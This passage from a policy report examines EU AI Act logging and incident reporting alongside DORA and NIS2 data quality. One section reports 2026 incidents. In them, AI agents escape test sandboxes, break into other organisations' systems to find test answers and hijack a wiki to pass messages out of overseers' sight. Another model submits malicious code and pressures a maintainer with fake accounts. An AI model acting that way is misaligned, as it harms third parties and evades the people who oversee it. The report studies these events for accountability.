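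The paper's legal claim is more doubtful. The paper argues that system logs alone are not enough to comply with Article 12 when people and high-risk AI work together. The strongest argument for this is that Article 12 logs must help deployers monitor how a system operates, which is difficult without knowing what its users do. But Article 12 explicitly requires the names of human checkers only for remote biometric identification, which suggests that legislators did not intend to require them everywhere.

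*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) takes a more cautious position, which seems to fit the legal text better. It accepts that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty, and relies mainly on Article 14, which requires effective human oversight. A log can meet the literal requirements of Article 12 without showing that such oversight was possible.

Some companies will record more than the law requires because their engineers need it. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that installed Langfuse, an open-source tool for tracing calls to language models, to find bugs and prepare for Article 12. Its engineers could then inspect the inputs and outputs behind customers' complaints. But the system identified only the customer organisation, not the individual who checked a result. Identifying individuals would have meant rebuilding parts of the login and logging systems,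 and might have conflicted with employees' privacy.

To record approvals, companies could use a voluntary standard from OWASP, a software security organisation, which *Agentic process evidence* (2026) cites. Under this standard, logs of an AI system's security-critical actions include who approved each action, when, with what parameters and with what outcome.

### A hiring tool with six months of logs

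Suppose an employer starts using a hiring tool on 1 January, after the logging duties take effect, and both the employer and the provider delete each log entry after six months. If a recruiter notices on 1 October that the tool seems to reject women more often than equally qualified men, the logs from January through March will already be gone.

The three missing months make the pattern harder to confirm. If 50 women and 50 men apply each month, and the tool rejects 60% of the women and 50% of the men, a standard statistical test would have about an 86% chance of detecting the difference with nine months of logs, but only about 69% with six. Small employers may therefore lose older logs before they have collected enough to be confident that there is a difference.

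The cause is also uncertain. The tool may have discriminated from the first day because of its training data, or an update in March may have introduced the problem. The logs from April onwards would be the same either way. But women who applied in January have a claim if the tool discriminated from the start, and may not if the update caused the problem. Discrimination from the start would also mean that the provider's tests before release missed the fault.

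| Question | What can the investigator still establish? |
|---|---|
| Does the current version discriminate? | Yes, by submitting pairs of test applications that differ only in the applicant's sex |
| Did the tool discriminate from April to September? | Probably, if the logs contain its decisions and the investigator can match them to applicants |
| Did it discriminate before April? | Partly, by running the old version on applications that the employer still has |
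| Did an update introduce the problem? | Only if the provider kept the old versions or a detailed record of changes |
| Did recruiters check the tool's decisions before April? | Probably not, unless the employer kept separate records |

Other documents may help. Article 18 of the Act requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years, and it may describe the version sold in January. Rejected applicants may still have their emails. But rerunning an old version shows what the tool would have decided under the settings the investigator chose, and the employer may have used different ones.

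The employer also has to stop the deletion quickly. If it spends October discussing whether the pattern is real, it will lose the logs from April as well.

This employer and provider arguably broke the law. Article 19 requires a period *appropriate to the purpose*, and six months may be too short for a tool whose errors become visible only across hundreds of decisions. The draft European standard also supports a longer period if a lost job counts as irreversible harm. But a company setting its deletion schedule in January cannot know when someone will notice a pattern, and six months is the only definite number it has until a regulator or court rules.

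### Should companies keep logs for longer?

Longer retention would help most where harm emerges slowly, as in hiring, credit and education. If an agent deletes a database, somebody will usually notice within hours, so keeping logs for six months is ample.

Privacy is the main objection to keeping these logs. The hiring tool's logs may contain the CVs of rejected applicants, who may not want a software company to keep their employment history. Even routine security logs can contain personal data, such as IP addresses (European Data Protection Supervisor [EDPS], 2024). Replacing names with pseudonyms would only partly help, because the rest of a CV can still identify a person.

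Keeping logs also creates a security risk. An agent's log may contain passwords, private messages and confidential documents, so a company that keeps two years of them is an attractive target for thieves. Encryption and strict limits on access would reduce the risk, but less reliably than not keeping the data.

Storage cost is a minor concern for text logs. If each application in the example produces 100 kilobytes of log, a year's 1,200 applications would fill 120 megabytes. Agents that save screenshots of every step need far more space, so their operators have a better case for deleting logs early.

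Ezell and colleagues propose a compromise in which companies keep full logs for a default period and extend it when an incident needs investigation. They would also allow longer periods from the outset for riskier uses, such as agents that handle money. Extending the period after an incident works for sudden failures. It would not have saved the hiring logs, because nobody knew there was anything to investigate until October, but a longer period set in advance would have.

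Companies could also keep less sensitive records for longer. Monthly counts of applicants and rejections by sex, together with every version of the model, would have shown when the disparity began without the need to store CVs. But someone has to choose the categories beforehand, so a provider that counted rejections only by sex could not use the totals to discover discrimination by postcode. For hiring, it would probably be best to keep full logs for a year or two, under strict access rules, and counts and model versions for much longer.

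### General-purpose models have no logging duty

Article 12 of the AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems, but the Act has no equivalent for general-purpose models, even those with systemic risk. Many agents are therefore exempt from the logging requirement. For example, a coding assistant built on a general-purpose model is usually not a high-risk system, so neither the model's developer nor the company that built the assistant has to log its actions under the Act.

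The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills only part of this gap. Under Commitment 9, signatories keep the information they gather about a serious incident for at least five years, much longer than six months, but this covers only what the company still has when it starts gathering. Under the code's third draft, which Ezell and colleagues quote, signatories were to report the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable" and analyse the root cause, but this did not oblige them to keep enough records to reconstruct it.

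Much of the evidence may disappear early. In May 2025 Anthropic kept its commercial customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers opt out of storage, except where the law required it. If harm came to light two months after an agent acted, and nothing had flagged the conversation, the model's developer might have no record of the conversation. The investigation would then depend on whatever the agent's operator had chosen to keep.

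## What happened when AI agents caused incidents in 2026?

In 2026, AI agents that companies were testing or training got into computer systems belonging to other organisations. These incidents were the first real test of Article 55, the AI Act's reporting duty for the most capable models. Lawyers still disagree about whether the companies had to report them, and most of what the public knows about them did not come from official reports.

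### OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It ran them as agents in a sandbox with no direct internet access and switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI wrote that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories between 11 and 13 July. An internal research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers with more safeguards, did the rest.

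Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and announced it on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system but did not know whose system it was. By then it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI received an alert about its own systems on 19 July and connected it to the Hugging Face break-in the next day. It had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. Without records at both companies, they might have kept investigating the events as separate incidents. OpenAI (2026) announced its models' role on 21 July.

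A senior Commission official said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told the Commission about their incidents before making them public (Foo, 2026, Reuters). If so, OpenAI told the Commission within about a day of making the connection.

But there had been warnings for weeks. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged a similar test, and the staff on call decided not to stop it. OpenAI later acknowledged that some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier. If the AI Act covered near misses, the AI Office might have heard about the problem more than six weeks before the breach.

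### Anthropic's incidents at three organisations

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had broken into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the break-ins happened in the summer, but gives no exact dates.

Anthropic briefed the Commission before this announcement, but there is no public confirmation that it filed a formal incident report. A briefing can contain the same facts as a report, but it need not answer a fixed set of questions, and officials may not record it in a way that lets anyone count it or compare it with others.

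In October, Anthropic disclosed several more unintended actions by its models. In the best-known case, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Anthropic reported this to the US government. It is not publicly known whether the AI Office also received a report.

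### The German wiki and RubyGems

In the spring, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki. Over two months they wrote roughly 18,000 posts there, using the site to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI, whose leadership had known for weeks, confirmed it on 5 September.

Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report but would not say when. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the incident. Both accounts seem to be based on the same Commission remarks, in which Regnier warned companies that incident reports were "not just a tick-box". The Next Web's account is more specific, so OpenAI probably did file. Euractiv may have meant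 only that no report had arrived before the researchers went public. The reports are not public, so an outsider cannot easily check whether OpenAI filed one.

In May, OpenAI's agents allegedly tried to exploit a flaw in the software registry RubyGems. Independent researchers revealed the incident on 11 September. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. A week later the Commission confirmed that it had received no formal report.

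Soares describes this as a failure to submit a report that the Act required (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026). That claim goes further than what the spokesperson told Euractiv. If OpenAI's account is right, there was little to report. If the researchers are right but the attempt failed, it may have been a near miss, which Article 55 does not cover.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

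In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the institute concluded that no harm resulted.

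The institute also replayed the scenario, which is rarely possible after a physical accident. The model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person, although it often answered, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. An incident report written in the first few days could not have included this finding.

There is no public sign that anyone reported this test to the AI Office. Article 55 puts the reporting duty on the provider, so the institute had no duty to report. Anthropic would have had to report the event, even though it happened during the institute's test.

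| Incident | Event | Discovery | Public disclosure | Report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI linked it to its models on 20 July | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) | Yes; OpenAI apparently told the Commission by 21 July |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | Summer | By 30 July | 30 July | Briefing by 30 July; no formal report publicly known |
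| German wiki | Spring | OpenAI's leadership knew weeks before 5 September | Around the start of September; OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September | Probably; date not public |
| RubyGems | May | By 11 September | 11 September | No formal report as of 18 September |
| UK AI Security Institute's test | July | By 18 September | By 18 September; full accounts in October | None publicly known |

The Hugging Face breach became public within days because the victim noticed and disclosed it. The wiki and RubyGems incidents, which did little or no visible damage, took months to become public. Later cases were also disclosed slowly. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes how OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies,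 and did so only when a newspaper asked. The date an incident becomes known is therefore a poor guide to when the agent misbehaved.

### Did the companies have to report?

OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach only if Article 55 covered the models involved and the breach was a "serious incident".

The main argument against a duty is the research exemption in Article 2(8). Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the exemption probably applies because the model was unreleased and the test was internal. He adds that Article 55 concerns providers of models already on the market. The lawyer Zhang Ying points out in Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. An internal research model may therefore not legally count as a general-purpose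 model.

These arguments fit the text well for the research model, but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade association, points out that Sol was a released product available in Europe. Article 2(8) exempts only testing done before a model reaches the market. Sol's part in the breach was also more than trivial. One agent running on it executed code on a Hugging Face server, and another copied rows from a private dataset.

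Article 55 attaches duties to the model, not to the product built around it. It would therefore seem a weak defence if OpenAI replied that it tested Sol without the safeguards customers get, and so not as the product it sold. The argument from Sol holds only if the model was on the European market by 11 July.

Herbosch and his co-author Hannes Bastians concluded that this incident was reportable but later ones may not be. Sol's role supports both parts of that conclusion, because OpenAI would have had a much better case for not reporting the incident if the research model had acted alone.

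Among other arguments, supporters of a wider duty say that Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and that agents inside another company's servers are operating in such conditions. But Article 3 defines this testing as the temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. An accidental escape fits that definition poorly.

The Commission told Soares that providers' duties apply throughout a model's lifecycle, from the start of its main training run until its retirement. This makes sense for a model that later goes on sale, since its risks may originate in training, but is less convincing for one that never does. OpenAI's first announcement called the research model "pre-release", but a week later the company said it was a prototype it had never intended to release. Whether the lifecycle argument works for this model could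 depend on OpenAI's original intention, which outsiders have little way to check.

The Commission also told MLex (2026) that using a model internally might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies not to assume that models they keep in-house are outside the Act. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, offers some support. It says the duties should not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. This implies that some internal uses do count. Running a research prototype that breaks into another company might be one of them, but a recital cannot override an exemption in the articles themselves.

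Article 2(8) of the Act contains no exception for experimental agents that escape. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, told MLex that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" when this happens, which is persuasive as a view of what the law should achieve. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to clarify its reading and said that deciding case by case does not give companies legal certainty.

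Even if Article 55 covered the models, the breach may not have been a serious incident. Fischer and Presta note that it arguably caused none of the harms the Act lists. The Commission's non-binding guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. OpenAI had also committed to reporting such breaches by signing the Code of Practice, whether or not the Act clearly required it.

The Hugging Face breach was probably reportable because a released model took part and OpenAI had signed the code. It probably would not have been reportable if only a research model had taken part and the company had not signed. This is a serious flaw for counting such events, because whether a breach appears in the data can depend on which model the agents ran on, which has little to do with how dangerous their behaviour was.

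### What the Commission did next

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August. Later that month the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, asking how they secure their models, allow outside testing and monitor their models' use. In *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, Borak (2026) describes the requests as the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act. The European Commission reports that its scientific panel of independent experts held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

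OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents about their incidents. The AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent both companies requests for information, according to a report by the journalist Luca Bertuzzi that Constantin summarised in October. The Commission has not publicly confirmed that assessment.

In November the Commission followed up by asking both companies how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The reporting duty had been in force for 15 months, but the Commission was still asking for the number of incidents, so the reports had evidently not given it a reliable count, even for two of the best-known developers.

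Answers to such requests may be better data than the incident reports. The Commission can put the same questions to every company, include events below the reporting threshold, and fine companies that supply incomplete information. But it has to know what to ask about, and the answers arrive months after the events.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. An investigation on that basis might not settle whether the companies had to report them, and would still face the same objection about research and testing.

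### Where the details came from

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026) points out that the public learned of the year's incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and the companies that agents had breached. These sources gave researchers an unusually full picture of the Hugging Face breach, but it took six weeks to assemble.

Hugging Face, the victim, published the first detailed account, a technical timeline, on 27 July. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, it grouped roughly 17,600 actions by the agents into 6,280 clusters, with times to the minute. The timeline was 23 pages long. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI's update at about the same time consisted of seven bullet points.

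Hugging Face's records of the incident began when the agents broke in, so they could show what the agents did there but not why OpenAI had failed to stop them. OpenAI gave more of that history in a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. According to Küsters's summary of the talk, the agents' message-passing was discovered only through an unrelated outage, about two months after it began. But OpenAI wrote in its technical report three weeks later that an internal team had seen some of this activity in late May. Anyone who had classified the incident from the talk would have recorded a failure to detect the problem, even though at least part of the failure was in how OpenAI responded to it.

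The sources also give different start dates for the incident. Hugging Face's timeline begins on 9 July, with the agents' first action on its systems, whereas OpenAI dates the compromise itself to 11–13 July. Both are correct, but a database that combined them would need a rule for choosing which date to record.

Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, independently assessed the models' behaviour, and the security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check its main findings. These reviews make OpenAI's account more credible, but they were voluntary, and GovAI's brief notes that such investigations were too limited in scope to answer some important questions. The public has no comparable forensic record for the wiki and RubyGems incidents, and relies largely on the researchers who found the activity and on OpenAI's responses.

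The Commission does not appear to have published any of the incident reports it received. It has mainly released remarks by officials saying that a report exists, that it must describe remedies precisely, or that none has arrived. Confidentiality rules and continuing inquiries may explain some of this. European law also does not require an independent investigation of a serious incident, or require developers to share what they learned with one another. So far, almost all the useful information about why these agents misbehaved is in documents that no reporting rule required anyone to publish.

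## How good were the first data collected under DORA and NIS2?

Financial firms reported more than 3,000 major incidents in DORA's first year, while the AI Act's reporting duty for high-risk systems has probably produced no reports yet. But the published DORA figures don't show how many of those incidents involved AI, because the reporting form has no question about it. The public NIS2 figures are even weaker, because they seem to combine reports made under different laws, and the national authorities that supply them may apply quite different thresholds.

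### Several reports for each incident

Both laws require companies to report an incident in stages. Under DORA, a financial firm sends an initial notification within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. A firm that takes 23 hours to classify an incident therefore has only one hour left to report it. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the initial notification and covers the incident's effects, such as the number of customers affected. The final report is due within a month of the latest intermediate report and gives the root causes, the costs and the repairs.

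NIS2 has similar stages. According to *NIS2 and GDPR reporting templates* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, a company sends an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within one month. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, says the authority should respond to the company within 24 hours where possible.

Reporting in stages could produce useful data. The DORA form lets firms correct their earlier answers and reclassify an incident as no longer major. A supervisor that kept every version could measure how often a firm's first explanation of a failure turns out to be wrong. The published DORA figures use only incidents with a final report.

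### What the first DORA report found

The European Supervisory Authorities are three EU bodies that coordinate the supervision of banks, insurers and securities markets. DORA requires them to publish yearly figures. They published the first set on 3 June 2026 in their *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026), which counts 3,383 major incidents in 2025, an average of 282 a month.

Firms classified 51% of these incidents as system failures, 27% as external events, 18% as payment-related and 10% as cybersecurity-related. They could choose more than one type per incident. A failure at another company, such as a software supplier, caused 29% of all incidents. About a third affected more than one country, and 8% affected more than ten.

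Most incidents did little visible damage. Almost 60% affected fewer than 1,000 clients or none at all, and only 30 affected more than a million transactions. The authorities suggest that firms detected problems early and contained them well, but the totals would look the same if most of the faults had been minor from the start. The individual reports could help test the authorities' explanation, because they record when each firm detected the incident and when it restored services. A researcher could check whether incidents that firms detected sooner affected fewer clients than similar incidents they detected later.

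The report divides the number of incidents by the number of firms, which gives 0.18 incidents per firm overall, 0.57 per bank and 0.23 per payment company. This denominator is crude because a bank with ten million customers counts the same as a small crowdfunding platform.

Banks and payment companies already had to report major incidents under a payments law from 2018, so they have had more practice. The authorities acknowledge that these firms' higher rates may partly reflect better reporting.

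The individual reports contain a better denominator, because firms must give both the number and the percentage of clients affected. If a bank reports that a fault affected 5,000 clients, or 2% of those who use the service, the service must have 250,000 users. The same calculation works for daily transactions, but only for firms that had a major incident. The authorities could also use only some of the answers in these fields, because others contained errors they could not correct.

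### Errors and gaps in the DORA data

About 15% of the major incidents that firms notified in 2025 had no final report by 5 February 2026, so the authorities excluded them. If the 3,383 incidents are the other 85%, roughly 600 are missing.

The missing incidents are probably not a random sample. A firm that notified an incident on 31 December and sent one intermediate report three days later had to file its final report by about 3 February. In most of the open cases, therefore, the firm had either missed its deadline or kept sending updated intermediate reports, perhaps because it could not find the cause. If AI failures are harder to diagnose than broken servers, the published figures undercount them. The authorities plan to help national supervisors pursue overdue cases in 2026.

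The authorities had no full set of automatic validation rules in the first year, so they ran basic checks after reports arrived and accepted about 93% of submissions. They also had to standardise formats and country codes and translate some of the text. A report that passed these checks was readable and roughly complete, but its contents could still be wrong.

The financial figures are the least reliable. Almost 40% of the reports gave costs of zero, about 10% gave less than €1,000, and 15% left the field blank. The authorities suspect that some of the zeros are wrong, because firms should have counted the time their staff spent on the incident. About a third of firms filled in the field for money recovered with answers that the authorities could not reconcile with one another, and some had entered dates.

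The form may have added to the confusion. The value of affected transactions must be entered "in units", but the form gives 2.5 as the correct way to write €2,500. A bank that followed this example in the cost field would enter a loss of €500,000 as 500, which would look negligible. It is not known whether any bank did this.

Classification was also inconsistent. The authorities suspect that banks underreported payment-related incidents because they didn't tick every incident type that applied. In the small sector of companies that collect and publish market data, one firm applied the criteria for a major incident differently for much of the year, which inflated the whole sector's count. A researcher who compared sectors without reading the footnote explaining this might have concluded that these companies had unusually fragile systems.

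One failure can also produce many reports. On 27 February 2025 a faulty storage component stopped T2, the system through which banks in the euro area settle large payments, for about 10 hours. On 28 April a blackout in Spain and Portugal cut off branches, card terminals and internet connections. Each firm had to file its own report if the event was a major incident for it, so the monthly totals for February and April rose sharply. Two other events caused a similar rise in May.

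A supplier can file one combined report for the firms it serves only if they are in the same country, have the same supervisor and have that supervisor's permission. The largest banks must always report individually. If a supplier's fault disrupts 40 small banks in each of two countries, one country's supervisor might receive a single report and the other's might receive 40.

The authorities expect a new IT tool with automatic checks to improve the data from 2026. Software can easily reject a report with a date in a money field or a blank where the amount should be, but it won't detect that a bank forgot to include its staff's time or chose the wrong type of incident. More complete reporting will also make it harder to compare 2026 with 2025, because the count will rise even if the number of actual incidents doesn't.

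### Where an AI failure would appear on the DORA form

Every firm under DORA uses the same form, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/302* (2025). The form has 76 numbered fields, but none is for stating whether an AI system was involved, and none of the fixed answers mentions AI.

In the final report, a firm must choose one or more of five broad root causes: malicious actions, process failure, system failure or malfunction, human error, and external event. It then selects more detailed causes within each one it chose. AI failures could fall under any of the five, as these invented cases illustrate.

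| AI failure | Likely root cause on the form |
|---|---|
| An update makes a credit model reject reliable borrowers | Process failure: insufficient software testing |
| A supplier changes its fraud detection model, which then blocks valid cards | External event: third-party failure |
| Instructions hidden in an email make an AI assistant send out account data | Malicious actions: fraudulent actions |
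| An employee gives an agent the wrong customer file | Human error: mistake |
| An agent that was asked to tidy a database deletes it | System failure: other |

The form is worst at recording the last case, which would interest AI safety researchers most. The detailed options for system failures cover hardware, networks, incompatible or badly configured software, and "software performance". The form's examples of poor performance are slow responses, excessive use of resources and inefficient queries. An agent that works quickly but does the wrong thing fits none of these well, so the firm would probably choose "other" and explain in its own words.

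The five categories can also separate failures caused by the same fault. If two banks use the same faulty model, one could reasonably blame its own testing and report a process failure, while the other could reasonably blame the supplier and report an external event. The finding that system failures caused half of all incidents therefore can't be used to estimate how often AI was responsible.

A supervisor with access to the full reports could do better, because firms must describe the sequence of events that led to the incident, the software affected and the lessons they learned. The supervisor could search these descriptions for AI systems, or have a language model classify them and check a sample by hand. The resulting count would be a minimum, since a bank might write "scoring engine" or "decision software" without mentioning that it contained a machine learning model.

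Supervisors could also find AI cases by supplier name. When an incident starts at another company, the reporting firm must give that company's name and identification code. DORA also requires financial firms to list their technology contracts in a register, which the European Supervisory Authorities plan to combine with the incident reports. A supervisor could then list every major incident that began at a known AI supplier. The list would miss incidents involving models that banks build themselves.

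Coverage of near misses is narrower. Firms can voluntarily report "significant cyber threats" that have not yet caused a major incident, using a separate form with 20 fields. A bank could use it to report an attempted attack on its AI assistant, but not a mistake by the assistant that nearly sent a large payment to the wrong person.

Several minor incidents with the same apparent cause can together count as a major one, and the firm must then report how often they happened. An AI system that repeatedly makes the same minor error could in principle enter the data this way, if someone at the firm notices the pattern.

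### What the NIS2 statistics show

ENISA publishes anonymised totals of the incidents that national authorities report to it, through a system called CIRAS. Otmar Lendl of CERT.at, the Austrian computer emergency response team, criticised these statistics in CERT.at's *Incident Reporting* (2026) after seeing ENISA present them to the national response teams. Most of his complaints concern what the totals include.

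The series seems to mix reports from different laws. Its first eight years contain only incidents from a sector labelled "other", which Lendl believes are telecoms companies' reports under separate rules. Reports under the first NIS directive, the predecessor of NIS2, appear only from 2020. An increase between 2019 and 2020 would therefore show that data from a new law had been added, not necessarily that security had worsened.

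NIS2 makes the problem worse because countries are putting it into national law at different times. Austria's rules, for example, were due to take effect later in 2026. Suppose two countries each receive 100 reports a year under the old rules and 300 under the new ones, and one switches a year before the other. Each country's reports jump once, but their combined total rises from 200 to 400 to 600, which looks like steady growth over two years. Lendl suggests plotting reports by the number of months since NIS2 took effect in each country, which would make the jump visible.

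Lendl's most serious criticism concerns the causes of incidents. For years, system failures far outnumbered malicious actions in ENISA's figures and in Austria's data. In 2025 malicious actions overtook system failures, and neither the published charts nor ENISA's presentation explained why. Lendl compares this to hospital statistics in which violence suddenly replaced accidents as the main reason for emergency treatment, a change nobody would publish without first checking whether it came from one city or from a new way of collecting the data.

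One possible explanation is a change in who reports. Lendl found that in Austria, voluntary reports involve malicious activity much more often than compulsory ones. In an invented example, 10% of 900 compulsory reports and 70% of 100 voluntary reports concern attacks, so attacks make up 16% of the total. If the number of voluntary reports rises to 1,500 and nothing else changes, that share rises to almost 48%. The actual number of attacks may also have increased in 2025, but the published totals don't show whether it did.

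It is also unknown how much reporting differs between countries. Lendl heard that one medium-sized country receives even fewer reports than Austria. According to *Incident Reporting*, ENISA's infographic for companies, member states may define the details themselves, so national rules can differ. A small country with a low threshold could contribute more reports than several large ones, and the European total would then mainly reflect reports from that country.

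Lendl wrote of the statistics as they stood in February 2026, "I don't think they are fit for decision making." He accepts that ENISA may be unable to publish figures for named countries, so he proposes publishing the spread across the 27 countries instead, for example in reports per inhabitant, the share of incidents that are significant and the mix of causes. Large differences would then need an explanation.

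That verdict seems fair for the uses he discusses, such as judging whether attacks are increasing. His evidence that reporting varies between countries is thinner because it comes from Austrian data and conversations with colleagues, but he asks ENISA to check for differences and does not claim to have measured them. The data are even less suitable for studying AI because the breakdowns he describes are by sector and broad cause. An AI system's failure at a hospital would be counted simply as a malfunction in the health sector.

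### The new NIS2 form

Companies' NIS2 reports should soon become more uniform. The European Commission's *NIS2 Cooperation Group adopts common templates for incident reporting* (2026) describes how national governments, the Commission and ENISA agreed on common templates on 26 May 2026. The Commission plans to make them mandatory in every member state. Earlier templates were non-binding, according to MLex's *New cybersecurity guidelines focus on incident reporting under EU's NIS2 Directive*.

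Common templates would address only part of Lendl's criticism. If every country asks for the cause in the same way, ENISA can add up the answers with more confidence. But countries using the same form can still disagree about which incidents are serious enough to report. Readers also couldn't tell whether a jump in reported attacks came from voluntary reports unless ENISA published voluntary and mandatory reports separately.

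The DORA data suggest that a binding form does not by itself produce clean reports. In 2025, financial firms all had the same form and instructions, yet some reports gave dates where they should have given amounts of money, and one firm used its own definition of a major incident. NIS2 covers organisations as different as hospitals, power companies and cloud providers, so their first reports on a common form are unlikely to be cleaner.

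It was also unclear at first how much detail the new templates would require. Ropes & Gray warned that they might standardise the existing questions or add new ones. A question about AI would be easy to add before the Commission makes the form mandatory, but harder to add later without making earlier and later reports difficult to compare.

### A bank's credit model rejects the wrong people

Suppose a bank builds its own AI model to decide on consumer loans and starts using it in January 2028, after the AI Act's postponed rules take effect. On 25 April an update makes the model treat a blank income field as zero income. The bank discovers the fault at 9 a.m. on 9 May, after several complaints. By then the model has wrongly rejected 900 people.

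DORA covers this failure only if it compromised the security of the bank's network and information systems and also harmed its data or services. It clearly harmed the loan service, but it less obviously compromised security. If the update overwrote the stored incomes with zeros, it damaged the integrity of the bank's data, and the failure would count as an incident. If the stored data stayed correct and the model processed it incorrectly, the bank could argue that its systems were secure throughout.

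The incident would also have to qualify as major. The criteria include how long it lasted, whether different clients complained repeatedly and whether the bank is likely to breach regulatory requirements. Two weeks of wrong rejections would probably meet enough of them if lending counts as a critical service. But the number of affected clients on the form might be far below 900, because some applicants may never have been clients of the bank.

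The bank would not file a NIS2 report, because DORA's reporting rules replace those of NIS2 for banks. If the fault had started at the cloud provider running the model, the provider might have to file a NIS2 report.

Under data protection law, the bank must notify the data protection authority of a personal data breach within 72 hours where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Accidentally overwriting people's incomes could be such a breach, but misreading correct data would not be, even though applicants could complain about decisions based on the false information.

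Under the Commission's reading of the AI Act, the bank has to report only a large-scale infringement of fundamental rights. Suppose the income field is blank mostly for recent immigrants, whose employers abroad do not appear in the bank's data. The fault would then mainly hurt people of foreign origin, and the bank would probably have to report discrimination. If the blanks were spread evenly across the population, the bank probably would not have to report the fault.

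The table shows the possible reports if the bank classifies the incident as major at 3 p.m. on 9 May and submits each one at its deadline.

| Law | When the bank has to report | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | The fault compromised the bank's systems or data, and the incident is major | Financial supervisor | 7 p.m. on 9 May, 7 p.m. on 12 May, and 12 June |
| NIS2 | Never, but a cloud provider might have to | National cybersecurity authority or response team | 24 hours, 72 hours and one month |
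| Data protection law | The update altered stored personal data and put people at risk | Data protection authority | 9 a.m. on 12 May |
| AI Act | The rejections infringed fundamental rights on a large scale | Market surveillance authority | 24 May at the latest |

The same mistake in the same model could therefore lead the bank to file three sets of reports or none. If the model misread correct data and the blank fields were spread evenly, the bank might have had no duty to report anything, even though 900 people would have lost loans. Unreported failures are a worse problem for researchers than duplicate reports, which they can at least find.

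The three reports would also describe the event differently. The DORA report might describe a process failure caused by insufficient software testing, while the data protection report would describe altered personal data. Only the AI Act report would have to concern an AI system.

### Could anyone join the reports?

The national financial supervisor would have the best chance of matching the DORA report to the AI Act report. The AI Act normally makes it the market surveillance authority for AI systems that banks use in their financial services, so it would hold both. It would also know the bank's name and the dates.

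At the 2025 rate of 0.57 major incidents per bank, an average bank reports one about every 21 months, so two reports from the same bank in the same fortnight very likely concern the same event. Matching reports this way would be less certain for the largest banks, which probably report more often.

The data protection report is harder to match because a different authority holds it. On the DORA form, the firm selects which other authorities it has informed, and "Data Protection Authority" is one of the options, but there is no field for that authority's case number. Market surveillance authorities are not a named option, so a bank would have to choose "other" and write in that it had filed a report under the AI Act.

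National supervisors send DORA reports to the European Supervisory Authorities and the European Central Bank, whereas the Commission receives the AI Act reports. They would have to exchange reports before either side could study AI failures in banks across Europe.

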